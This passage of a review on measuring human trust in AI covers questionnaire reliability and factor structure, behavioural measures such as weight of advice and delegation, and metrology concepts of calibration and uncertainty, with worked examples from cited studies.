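where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$ and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the total score. Suppose a scale has four items, each with variance 1, and every pair has a covariance of 0.5. The variance of the total is the sum of the four variances plus twice the covariances of the six pairs, or $4 + 2 \times 6 \times 0.5 = 10$. Alpha is then $\frac{4}{3}\left(1 - \frac{4}{10}\right) = 0.80$. If the items were unrelated, the total would have a variance of 4 and alpha would be 0.

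A high alpha is not evidence that a scale measures one thing, although researchers often treat it as such. For example, a questionnaire could have six statements about trust in a lesion classifier and six about enjoying gardening. If each item has variance 1, items on the same subject have a covariance of 0.8, and items on different subjects are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is $12 + 2 \times 30 \times 0.8 = 60$, because there are 30 same-subject pairs and each pair's covariance counts twice. Alpha is then $\frac{12}{11}\left(1 - \frac{12}{60}\right) = 0.87$, although the total score is meaningless.

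Alpha also rises with the number of items. With the same covariance of 0.5, alpha would be 0.80 for four items and 0.92 for twelve. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a meta-analysis of questionnaires about trust in automation, Razin and Feigh (2023) note that alpha assumes that every item reflects a single concept equally strongly and that the errors in different items are unrelated. McDonald's omega, a related statistic, allows items to differ in how strongly they reflect the concept. Razin and Feigh recommend an alpha of at least 0.8 for an established scale but treat values above 0.95 as a sign that some items are redundant.

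The medical AI scale has a high overall alpha (0.948) but does not measure a single dimension, since the one-factor model failed. To justify reporting one total score, researchers would need to show that the eight factors share a higher-level factor, which Larasati and colleagues do not test.

Reporting eight separate scores is not clearly justified either. One check for overlap between two factors divides the typical correlation between items from different factors by the typical correlation between items from the same factor. A ratio close to 1 means that people's answers barely distinguish the two factors. The ratio for perceived reliability and perceived helpfulness was 0.945, and five of the 28 pairs of factors exceeded 0.85, the stricter of two common limits. Such overlap would arise if people relied on a general impression to judge a product they had never used.

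### Does the medical scale predict anything?

A scale should also give similar results when the same people answer it twice. In a second survey, with 304 participants who tried prototypes of medical AI, Larasati and colleagues found a test-retest coefficient of 0.74 over 30 minutes to an hour. People can remember many of their answers for that long, so the researchers recommend waiting one to seven days.

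Scores on the eight factors correlated with answers to a single question about trust, with coefficients from 0.58 (understandability) to 0.85 (faith). These correlations support the scale, although the single question was itself unvalidated. They are also the main evidence linking the scale to trust as an attitude, because its items mostly concern perceived trustworthiness and personal preference.

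Larasati and colleagues then used all 16 items together to predict the answer to the trust question. Only three items made a statistically significant contribution, so the researchers concluded that the scale lacked predictive validity. That conclusion is too harsh, because when items overlap this much, a regression cannot separate their individual contributions, even if together they predict the outcome well. The test was also weak because the outcome was another rating from the same survey. As the researchers acknowledge, behaviour such as reliance would be a better outcome.

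### The Jian scale

The most widely used questionnaire in research on trust in AI is one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. Seven of its 12 items are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative, such as "I am wary of the system". Its designers found correlations of about −0.95 between ratings of trust and distrust, and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores on the negative items and average all 12.

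Scharowski and colleagues tested whether the scale works for AI. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data and recruited 1,500 US residents online, of whom 1,485 remained after data quality checks. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated vehicle, with one system performing well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one was shown in a staged scene approaching a crossing, apparently without slowing down for a pedestrian.

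After each video, participants answered the 12 items, with "AI" in place of "system". The researchers fitted a one-factor and a two-factor model to the 2,970 sets of answers:

| Model | Chi-squared (degrees of freedom) | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline for good fit | Low | Below 0.06 | At most 0.08 | At least 0.95 |
| One factor | 2,857 (54) | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
| Trust and distrust as two factors | 1,257 (53) | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.952 |

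The one-factor model met none of the guidelines. The two-factor model fit much better, but its RMSEA of 0.103 was still well above the researchers' chosen limit. The data therefore favour two factors over one, but do not show that two are enough to describe the answers.

Reliability was high for both the trust items (alpha 0.94, omega 0.95) and the distrust items (alpha 0.88, omega 0.89). The correlation between trust and distrust scores was −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 that the scale's designers had found convincing. Part of this correlation comes from the choice of videos, because the bad systems both lowered trust and raised distrust. The published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who had watched the same video.

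The scores also changed in the expected direction when the systems failed:

| Video | Trust (1–7) | Distrust (1–7) | Perceived risk (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 | 8 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 | 46 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 | 39 |
| Car, pedestrian in danger | 2.06 | 4.95 | 89 |

Whether the system performed well or badly accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores and 41% in distrust scores. These effects are large, but most people could easily tell a working chatbot from one that describes the sky as brown. A hospital choosing between classifiers that are 90% and 95% accurate would need to know whether the scale can detect much smaller differences in performance.

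Participants also trusted the dangerous car and the ignorant chatbot similarly little, although they saw about twice as much risk in the car. Both trust scores are near the bottom of the scale, so there may have been no room for a difference.

### Distrust or negative wording?

Every distrust item in the Jian scale is negative and every trust item is positive, so the two factors might reflect how people respond to negative statements. Some respondents misread or skim past such statements, and their answers then cluster separately. Similar artefacts have appeared in questionnaires about usability and website design. Razin and Feigh advise caution with any factor that rests only on the split between positive and negative items.

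Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording could explain their result, but argue that theorists have good reasons to separate trust and distrust. Distrust involves fear and suspicion and leads people to protect themselves, while a person can lack trust because they know nothing about a system. In their view, researchers need theory, not just statistics, to settle the structure of a psychological concept.

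They also compared the scores with the feelings that participants reported after each video. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. Negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two correlations in each pair should be about the same size.

But the same pattern could appear if some people tend to choose high numbers. They would score higher on trust, distrust, positive feelings and negative feelings. That would make every positive correlation stronger and every negative one weaker, which matches all four figures. It would also weaken the negative correlation between trust and distrust. The feelings data are therefore consistent with both explanations.

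A better test would vary wording and content independently. Researchers could add negatively worded statements about a lack of trust ("I have no particular confidence in this AI") and positively worded statements about distrust ("I make sure to protect myself from this AI's mistakes"). If answers grouped by content rather than wording, the case for a separate distrust factor would be much stronger. Another test, which Scharowski and colleagues suggest, is whether distrust predicts reliance differently from low trust.

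Their example of someone with high trust and high distrust is a person who trusts a chatbot to write poems but always checks its scientific references. This example may not require treating trust and distrust as two constructs, because the person trusts the chatbot for one task and distrusts it for another. Separate questionnaires for each task would remove the apparent conflict.

The choice of scoring still matters. For example, one user might average 6 on both the trust and the distrust items, while another averages 4 on trust and 3.2 on distrust. Reversing the distrust items and averaging all 12 gives both users 4.33, although the first has strong and conflicting views and the second is close to neutral. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately. That seems right whatever the cause of the second factor, because a reader can combine two published scores but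 cannot recover them from a single average.

### Short scales and scales for chatbots

The Jian scale has twelve questions, too many to ask repeatedly during a task. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) shortens it to three items, on which people rate how confident they are in an AI assistant, how reliable it is and how much they can trust it.

They first gave the full scale to two groups of 270 people, who read short descriptions of systems such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. The systems differed in performance in one study and in integrity in the other. For example, companies had paid to appear at the top of the low-integrity phone assistant's recommendations without the user's knowledge. Trust scores were much higher for the better system every time.

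This team also found two factors, though the item about being wary of the system belonged partly to both in the exploratory analysis. McGrath and colleagues say they cannot rule out an artefact of negative wording. They still average all 12 items, arguing that the scale's high internal consistency suggests the items measure a similar construct. The gardening example shows why that inference is weak.

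In two further studies, 182 and 180 participants answered either the full scale or the short one. The short scale separated good systems from bad ones at least as well as the full scale. Average scores for good and bad systems differed by 2.1 standard deviations for performance and 1.9 for integrity on the short scale, compared with 1.6 and 1.8 on the full scale. Both versions also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendation.

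That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose the three items partly for their strong correlation with such intentions, and no participant had to act on a recommendation. The short scale's alpha of 0.97 is also above Razin and Feigh's limit for redundancy. Three items reach 0.97 only if they correlate at about 0.92 on average, so the second and third questions add little information to the first. This redundancy may be acceptable for tracking changes during a task, but the short scale cannot show why trust changed, and it omits every distrust item.

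People can respond to chatbots emotionally as well as judge their competence. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) presents a scale that measures both affective and cognitive trust. It is a semantic differential, on which respondents rate something between pairs of opposite words. An exploratory analysis reduced 33 items to 27, of which 18 measure cognitive trust and nine measure affective trust. The two factors accounted for 43% and 23% of the variation in the answers. Each score differed sharply between conditions designed to produce high and low trust of that kind. The researchers then used the scale with conversational AI agents.

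The two parts have alphas of 0.98 and 0.96, which again suggests that some items are redundant. Razin and Feigh also object to the term "cognitive trust", because all trust depends on cognition, and prefer "capability-based trust". Under Lee and See's scheme, a judgement of capability is perceived trustworthiness, so researchers using the chatbot scale should check which items describe the system and which describe the user's attitude.

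### What existing questionnaires have in common

Razin and Feigh collected 173 experiments on trust in machines, published up to June 2021, and found 62 different questionnaires in them. Twelve of these accounted for nearly half of all uses, and the Jian scale alone appeared in 21.7% of the experiments. A third of the experiments used a questionnaire that the researchers had developed themselves, often with borrowed items. Of the 62 questionnaires, 24% had no analysis of reliability or validity, and another 24% had only Cronbach's alpha.

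Razin and Feigh nevertheless see a consensus emerging. They examined 25 questionnaires with several factors and adequate evidence of reliability and validity, and sorted their differently named factors into ten groups. Capability-based trust appeared in 76% of the questionnaires. Affective trust, which they define as trust that the system will support one's goals, appeared in 60%, and direct questions about trust appeared in 56%. Structural trust, the belief that the other party will follow laws and norms, appeared in 36%.

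They then combined results from 15 studies that had estimated how such factors are related. One group, which they call the shared mental model, covers a system's transparency, its ease of use and how well people understand it. After adjustment for publication bias, this group had a partial correlation of 0.52 with general trust and 0.42 with capability-based trust. General faith in technology mattered most when people first encountered a system, and less as they gained experience.

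How much consensus this shows depends on the sorting. Another team could reasonably have separated ease of use from transparency, since they are quite different qualities. The correlations also cannot show that understanding a system leads people to trust it, because people may feel that they understand a system they already trust. The ten groups include perceptions, attitudes and intentions to use a system, so a researcher who combines them into one trust score loses the distinctions that Lee and See drew.

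### Comparing scores across groups, languages and systems

A difference between two groups' scores is evidence of a difference in trust only if the items work in the same way for both groups. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. It requires a small addition to the reflective model, in which trust causes the answers. For item $i$ in group $g$,

$$x_{ig} = \nu_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}T + \varepsilon_{ig},$$

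where the new term $\nu_{ig}$ is the answer to expect from someone whose trust is at a fixed reference level, and $\lambda_{ig}$, the item's sensitivity to trust, may now differ between groups.

Researchers test invariance in stages. They first check that the same items belong to the same factors in each group (configural invariance). If $\lambda$ is also equal across groups (metric invariance), they can compare how trust relates to other variables, such as reliance. To compare average scores, they need $\nu$ to be equal as well (scalar invariance).

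Translation can easily break this last condition. Suppose a translator renders "I am wary of the AI" as "I am afraid of the AI". People who read the translation may choose an answer one point lower than equally distrustful people who read the original. The average of the five distrust items then falls by 0.2, and a researcher could mistake this drop for a national difference in distrust.

An item can also mean different things for different systems. "The system provides security" suggests physical safety in a car, but probably data protection in a chatbot. Scharowski and colleagues found that statistics for individual items did not differ substantially between their four videos, and pooled the answers. This is reassuring, but it does not test whether $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are equal. Their comparison of the good and bad chatbots is therefore better supported than their comparison of the good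 chatbot (4.57) with the good car (4.10). Both Scharowski and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues recruited only in the United States, so neither study provides evidence about translated questionnaires.

Differences in expertise cause the same problem. After watching a video, a lay person may agree that she understands how a medical AI system works, while a radiologist with the same knowledge of the system may disagree because he applies a higher standard. Even if a questionnaire passes a test of invariance, a tendency in one country to choose higher numbers on every item will appear in the model as higher trust.

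### Opinion polls

National polls often have room for only one or two questions about trust. When asked "How much do you trust AI?", one respondent may think of the chatbot that helps her with recipes, another of self-driving cars, and a third of software that screens job applicants. With a large representative sample, the pollster can estimate how the country would answer, but cannot tell which system people had in mind or what they would trust it to do.

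In experiments by McGrath and colleagues, people's general attitudes only partly predicted their trust in a particular system. The researchers measured participants' general tendency to trust machines before describing a specific AI system to them. Across four studies, nine of the ten correlations between this tendency and trust in the system were between 0.13 and 0.37, and the tenth was 0.58. A correlation of 0.37 means that the general tendency accounts for about 14% of the variation in trust. The correlations were stronger, from 0.41 to 0.73, among people who read about a system that had worked well. General attitudes therefore seem to matter most when people have no bad experience with the system.

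In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, average trust in a chatbot was 4.57 or 2.00, depending on how it had answered a few questions. A poll question about "chatbots" would cover both. Changes over time are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If fewer people say they trust AI than five years earlier, respondents may have become more suspicious of the same systems or may now be thinking of different ones.

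A question about "AI companies" has a clearer subject, but that subject is no longer a system. The question mostly concerns what Razin and Feigh call structural trust, meaning trust that a company will obey the law, keep its promises and treat people fairly. A patient can trust a lesion classifier to recognise melanoma but distrust its developer with her photographs, or think well of the developer but still want a dermatologist to check the result.

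Such questions are useful for studying public support for regulation or attitudes to an industry. A pollster who wants to measure trust in a specific system has to name the system, the task and what could go wrong. For example, a poll could ask whether people would trust a particular chatbot to tell them if two medicines are safe to take together. Many respondents will never have used the system, so the poll also needs a question about experience and a "don't know" option. Otherwise, the result will mix trust based on use with guesses based on reputation.

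## Measuring trust through behaviour

Because questionnaires record what people say about an AI system, some researchers observe what people do with it instead. But an action can have many causes besides trust, so *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) recommends calling behavioural measures "trust-related" rather than measures of trust.

### Answering twice

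In a common experiment, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system, the participant first answers a question alone. She then sees advice from a person or an AI system and can change her answer. The researchers repeat this for several questions and usually decide in advance when the advice will be wrong. The dermatologists who moved a slider in Küper and colleagues' study took part in such an experiment.

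Researchers need the person's first answer, given before seeing the AI system's advice, because people often agree with a system without its help. Suppose a doctor and a classifier each get 80% of yes-or-no cases right and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they will agree in 68% even if the doctor never looks at the advice.

When a question has a few fixed answers, researchers can calculate the switch fraction:

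$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{switches to the advised answer}}{\text{initial disagreements with the advice}}.$$

A doctor who disagrees with the system ten times and adopts its answer in four of those cases has a switch fraction of 0.4. For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}.$$

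Suppose an engineer estimates that a repair will take 40 hours, an AI system says 60, and she settles on 55. The weight she gave the advice is $(55-40)/(60-40) = 0.75$, because she moved three quarters of the way towards it. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it. People in such experiments tend to stick too closely to their first estimates, according to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025).

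The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, so researchers lose the cases where advice confirms what a person already thinks. It is also unstable when the two are close. If the engineer had started at 58 and moved to 61, her weight would have been 1.5. An average can mislead, since a mean of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway to the advice or from half ignoring it and half adopting it.

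Neither measure separates trust in the advisor from doubt about oneself. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, roughly corrected for this in experiments with two-option questions. They assume that a participant whose confidence in her first answer is $c$, on a scale from 0 to 1, would switch by chance with probability $(1-c)/2$. At a confidence of 0.2 this is 40%, so a switch fraction of 0.6 is only 20 percentage points above chance.

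People also switch answers because of arguments. In one of these experiments, an AI system argued against a correct answer in which students were, on average, 95% confident. Of the students who saw only a message with the AI's answer, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who discussed the question with the AI. A clever argument can change someone's mind about a physics question without changing what she thinks of its source. Researchers can also calculate weights on advice when the judge is a language model, as in *Human aversion?* (2025). Such a weight measures how far the advice moved an answer, whatever the reason.

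### Trust games

Economists use games played for money to measure trust between people. In a typical trust game, the first player receives £10 and can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Economists treat the amount the first player sends as a measure of her trust, because she may lose all of it.

Vereschak and colleagues found one study that similarly measured trust in an AI system by how much money people shared with it. They advise against such games because the results are unstable and mix trust with altruism and the fear of betrayal. For example, a generous player may send £5 without expecting any of it back. An experimenter can estimate the effect of generosity with a second game in which the other player can't return anything. If she still sends £3, only the other £2 depends on what she hopes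 to get back, and part of that may reflect a taste for gambling.

The amounts are even harder to interpret when the partner is an AI. A program has no use for money, so players have one less reason to be generous. A player may also assume that the researchers programmed it to return a fair share, in which case she is trusting the researchers. Comparing the amounts people send to humans and to AI systems would therefore not show which they trust more.

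### Delegating and checking

In a delegation experiment, researchers record whether a person hands a task over to an AI system or does it herself. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic model in which this choice depends on how people's trust in the automation compares with their confidence in themselves. If two people both expect an AI system to be right 70% of the time, the one who expects to get 50% right herself will probably delegate, and the one who expects to get 90% right probably won't.

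Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) point out in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* that people may delegate to a system they trust little because they are tired or lack time or expertise. Their employer may also order them to use it, or they may have no other way to get the work done.

Chiatti and colleagues asked 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano, mostly computer science students, about the order of events in seven short videos. After each question, participants saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They then said whether, for a similar task, they would reject the system's help, use it and verify the output, or delegate fully.

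Participants rated their trust 3 or 4 in 217 of the 392 trials, but chose full delegation in only 45 of those. Even at the highest rating, they preferred verification in 37 of 64 trials. They became more willing to delegate over the seven tasks, but their trust showed no matching trend. They may have become more comfortable with the AI, or just tired.

Researchers can measure how much people check an AI system's answers by recording whether they open the sources, how long they read them or how many tests they run. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online workers an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with two documents used to reach each verdict. People who trusted the system less tended to rely more on the documents.

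How much people check also depends on how easy checking is. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on sources only 22–28% of the time. In their own pilot, which had no time limit and showed the documents on the same screen, participants often read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes per claim and, instead of asking whether the claim was true, asked whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. Both changes were meant to shift attention from the documents to the AI, so how much participants checked in the final experiment partly reflects its design.

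Rules and ability also affect whether people check an AI system's output. A pharmacist whose employer requires a second check of every prescription will check software that she trusts completely. A patient who can't read an X-ray won't check the AI's reading, however suspicious he is. Baltes and colleagues report that some philosophers think monitoring someone is incompatible with trusting them. Those philosophers would count the pharmacist's check as evidence against trust, but under Lee and See's definition, she can trust the software and still check it.

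### Usage logs and signals from the body

Companies can observe delegation outside the laboratory through usage logs. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes how the AI company Anthropic studied users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. New users automatically approved all the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more autonomy.

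Growing trust could explain such a trend, but the article also mentions that users set more ambitious tasks over time and that the product kept improving. People who dislike an agent presumably also stop using it, so the remaining users would look more trusting even if nobody's attitude had changed.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that logs of chatbot conversations contain what users say next, but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions. A user who doesn't question an answer may have believed it, checked it in another window or lost interest.

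Physiological measures are appealing because people can't easily control them. Researchers have recorded heart rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats varies), skin conductance (which rises with sweat) and electrical activity in the brain. Stress tends to lower heart rate variability and raise skin conductance, and people may feel stress when they depend on a system they don't trust. But they also feel stress when the task is hard or a supervisor is watching, so these changes don't necessarily indicate distrust.

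Vereschak and colleagues reviewed two studies each of heart rate variability and skin conductance, and none found a relationship with trust. With so few studies, a link may still exist. They consider brain activity more promising, but neither of the two studies that recorded it examined its relationship with trust in any depth. To show that a signal reflects trust, an experiment would have to vary trust and workload separately. If skin conductance rose with workload but stayed the same when the system became less trustworthy, it would be a measure of workload rather than trust.

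### Why developers accept code

Makers of coding assistants can easily record the share of suggestions that developers accept. Baltes and colleagues object to treating this acceptance rate as trust. They found that only three of the 58 software engineering papers that mentioned trust defined it. In a second search, they found that one of 13 software engineering papers used Mayer and colleagues' definition. By comparison, 20 of 24 information systems papers drew on an established model of trust.

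These counts show that software engineers rarely define trust, but not how often they equate it with acceptance. Baltes and colleagues cite six papers with company co-authors as evidence that engineers do this, but attribute the practice only to "some" of them.

A simple calculation shows why it is a mistake. Suppose a developer needs 30 minutes to write a function correctly herself. An assistant offers a version straight away, and her team's tests can find any error in two minutes. Let $p$ be the probability, in her view, that the suggested code is correct. If she accepts the code and the tests fail, she has to write the function after all, so accepting costs her an average of

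$$2 + 30(1-p)$$

minutes. This is less than 30 minutes whenever $p$ is above about 0.07. She should accept the code even if she thinks it is probably wrong.

Suppose instead that there are no tests, and each error will take up ten hours of her time later. Accepting the code will take an average of $600(1-p)$ minutes, so it is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 0.95. A developer who considers the assistant 90% reliable would accept its code in the first team and reject it in the second. Her opinion of the assistant is the same in both, but a company that equates acceptance with trust would report that she trusts it only in the first. Baltes and colleagues call the first team's situation "trust laundering", because trust in the tests replaces trust in the assistant.

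Acceptance rates are still useful for some comparisons. If researchers randomly assign developers to one of two displays of the same suggestions, with the same tests and deadlines, a difference in acceptance shows that the display affects behaviour. They would need a questionnaire or interviews to find out whether the display changes behaviour by changing trust.

### Giving participants something to lose

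Many experiments on trust in AI lack the conditions that trust requires. Vereschak and colleagues reviewed 83 papers published from 2005 to the start of 2021 in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Only 22 of the papers defined trust, and they used 11 different definitions. Eight of these definitions mention positive expectations, and only three mention vulnerability.

The experiments also often failed to make participants vulnerable. In 12 studies, participants had nothing at stake. Only 20 of the 65 quantitative studies had real consequences, such as waiting a few seconds after each mistake or solving a tedious puzzle. Twelve studies used money, and in four of them participants could lose it as well as earn it. Most of the others relied on game points or imaginary harm. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility 1.5 out of 7.

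Vereschak and colleagues offer 16 guidelines, one of which is to make sure that decisions have consequences for participants, for example through payments that depend on the outcome. They argue that without vulnerability, an experiment measures confidence rather than trust. Payments have to be the right size, since people may ignore very small ones and perform worse under the pressure of very large ones. If the consequences are only virtual, researchers should assess how immersed participants are and whether they are likely to behave realistically. Another guideline is to separate responses to correct advice from responses to wrong advice, which only four of the 25 papers with behavioural measures did.

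Adding stakes to trust experiments is sensible, but stakes can change behaviour without changing trust. A bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to check an AI system's advice, so they may follow it less often even if they trust it just as much. A bonus of a few pounds also creates much less vulnerability than a doctor's risk of missing a melanoma.

Readers also have to check how a paper uses the terms "compliance" and "reliance". Vereschak and colleagues first define compliance as asking for a recommendation and reliance as following one, but they swap the two meanings when they discuss measures.

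### Studies that measured both attitude and behaviour

Several recent studies asked people about their trust and also recorded what they did or planned to do:

| Study | Measure of trust | Behaviour or intention | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | Five-item questionnaire | How far doctors moved towards the AI's answer | About 0.24 |
| Warren and colleagues | Questionnaire | Choosing to use the AI's verdict | 0.43 |
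| Chiatti and colleagues | One rating after each answer | Planned delegation of a similar task | 0.52 |

The correlation is strongest where participants only stated an intention, moments after rating their trust, and weakest where they revised an actual judgement. Three studies with such different tasks can't establish a pattern, but people may well try to be consistent when they answer two similar questions in a row. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, trust was also the strongest correlate of reliance, which was again measured as a stated intention.

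The middle figure is doubtful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same result, but also gives the correlation within each of three groups that saw different types of explanation. All three are negative, from −0.17 to −0.35. The overall correlation could be 0.43 only if the groups differed greatly in both average trust and average use of the AI's verdicts. That seems unlikely when only the explanations differed, so one set of figures probably contains an error.

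Chiatti and colleagues also compared each participant with herself. When a person's trust was one point above her own average, her odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 31. This is better evidence for a link between trust and delegation than the overall correlation, because it can't result from some people choosing high answers to every question.

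Weak correlations can also come from noisy measures. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_T R_B},$$

where $R_T$ and $R_B$ are the measurement reliabilities of the trust score and the behavioural measure. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.24. Researchers who report a weak link should therefore say how consistent people's behaviour was from one case to the next. Even with perfect measures, one overall rating of trust could not predict which particular answers a person will accept. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes a similar distinction between trust as a broad impression and reliance as a series of separate decisions.

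Two of the experiments by Jones and colleagues showed a clearer gap between ratings and behaviour. Students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first experiment, they saw the correct answer after each discussion. One group's assistant argued for the wrong answer to each of the first four questions. On the fifth question, 61% of this group still switched to the assistant's answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance. Afterwards, the group rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

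The contrast is striking but a little unfair. The students had been very unsure about the fifth question, and they gave their ratings after learning the answer. Their trust may have been higher when they decided to switch. The rating also asked how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation, which is closer to an intention than to trust.

The second experiment left out the correct answers. Students whose assistant had been wrong four times rated it higher for making mistakes (4.0 on a seven-point scale) than did students whose assistant had always been right (3.0). Yet 89% of the first group and 90% of the second switched their answer on the fifth question. The students seem to have noticed some of the errors without becoming any harder to persuade.

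Relying on a system can also change what people say about it, so the order of the questions matters. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a design that accounts for this by comparing the trust people report after one problem with whether they switch to the AI's answer on the next.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared attitudes and behaviour in an experiment with real money. Participants were asked how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT, another participant or nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisors, by 0.92 standard deviations, but donations did not differ significantly between the groups. The average donation was £25.80 after advice from ChatGPT, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice.

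Trust may still have affected behaviour. Advisors who suggested an amount recommended nearly the same donation on average, £36.70 for ChatGPT and £35.90 for the humans, so someone who followed ChatGPT closely would have given about as much as someone who followed a person. For these conversations, Maier and colleagues had the first choice, the suggestion and the final choice, which are enough to calculate the weight of advice. Comparing those weights would test the link between trust and behaviour much more directly than comparing average donations does.

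### Trust in agents that act

The experiments with correlations all concern AI systems that give answers or advice. Most earlier research does too, according to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026). The paper mentions an exception in which 248 people used an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. Their trust depended on the quality of the agent's plan and on how much they took part in carrying it out.

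Users of an agent must judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether its answer is correct. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends an email or changes a file. A switch fraction can't measure this judgement, because the user may have no first answer to compare with the agent's action.

Chiatti and colleagues propose recording three things: how much of a task the user hands over, how she checks the work, and whether she takes back control when something goes wrong. Suppose a user lets an agent send 20 emails, reads two of them and stops it when she notices a wrong address. A log that recorded only that she let the agent send the emails would make her look careless. Chiatti and colleagues have not yet tested the method. They plan to vary time pressure and stakes, and to ask users about trust at a few points during the task. Without those questions,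 the record would show how she supervised the agent but not whether she stopped reading after two emails because she trusted it or because she was in a hurry.

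## Measurement uncertainty, comparability and reference standards

Two laboratories can check whether their measurements of the same steel bar agree, but they usually can't do this for trust in the same coding assistant, because they question different people with different questionnaires and share no reference. Metrologists have rules for making results comparable, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) publishes in two documents from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), the international vocabulary of metrology and the guide to uncertainty.

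### Calibration and traceability

A thermocouple is a thermometer that produces a voltage. To calibrate it, a technician first records its voltage at several known temperatures, then uses the relation between voltage and temperature to convert later voltages into temperatures. JCGM (2012) includes both steps in instrument calibration, along with the uncertainties of the known temperatures and of the readings.

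The known temperatures used to calibrate a thermometer come from a reference thermometer, which must itself be calibrated against a better one, and so on up to a national laboratory. A result has metrological traceability if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference. Every link adds uncertainty. A traceable result can still contain a mistake or be too imprecise to use.

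Measurement results are comparable if they trace back to the same reference. JCGM gives the example of the distances from the Earth to the Moon and from Paris to London, which both trace back to the metre. Trust scores have no shared reference like this. Scharowski and colleagues found an average trust of 4.57 out of 7 in a chatbot that answered correctly, and the students in Shah and colleagues' study ended up rating their trust in Copilot's output at 3.31 out of 5. Rescaled to run from 0 to 100, these scores are about 60 and 58, but nobody knows whether the first represents more trust than the second.

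The reference at the top of the chain can be a unit like the metre, a physical sample or a procedure. Laboratories express the amount of the hormone lutropin in blood relative to a standard sample from the World Health Organization. For the Rockwell hardness of a metal, the reference is an agreed procedure.

Instruments also drift. Thermocouples, for example, degrade at high temperatures, which shifts their readings by an unknown amount. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national metrology institute, measures this drift with a thermocouple that contains a small piece of metal with a known melting point. The reading levels off while the metal melts, and the difference between that reading and the known melting point shows how far the instrument has drifted. Staff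 used to find the start of melting by eye, which was slow and prone to error. NPL's machine-learning algorithm now finds it automatically and gives an uncertainty for the result.

AI evaluators could check for drift in a similar way, by storing a copy of an old model and running it again whenever they change their test software. If the old model's score moves by more than its usual scatter, the test has changed.

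### Repeatability and reproducibility

Repeatability is the agreement between measurements that the same operator makes with the same procedure and equipment, in the same place and within a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement between measurements that different operators make in different places with different equipment. An evaluator who runs a model on a benchmark twice in one afternoon tests repeatability. If another laboratory runs the same model on the benchmark a month later, with its own software for presenting the questions and scoring the answers, comparing the two laboratories' results tests reproducibility.

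These terms are harder to apply to people than to objects such as steel bars, because people may remember their earlier answers when they repeat a questionnaire. If researchers wait until people have forgotten those answers, trust itself may have changed. A low correlation between the two sets of answers could therefore mean that the questionnaire is noisy or that people's trust changed.

### How uncertainties combine

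JCGM (2008) treats a result $y$ as a function $f$ of several inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$. If the inputs are independent, then

$$u^2(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 u^2(x_i),$$

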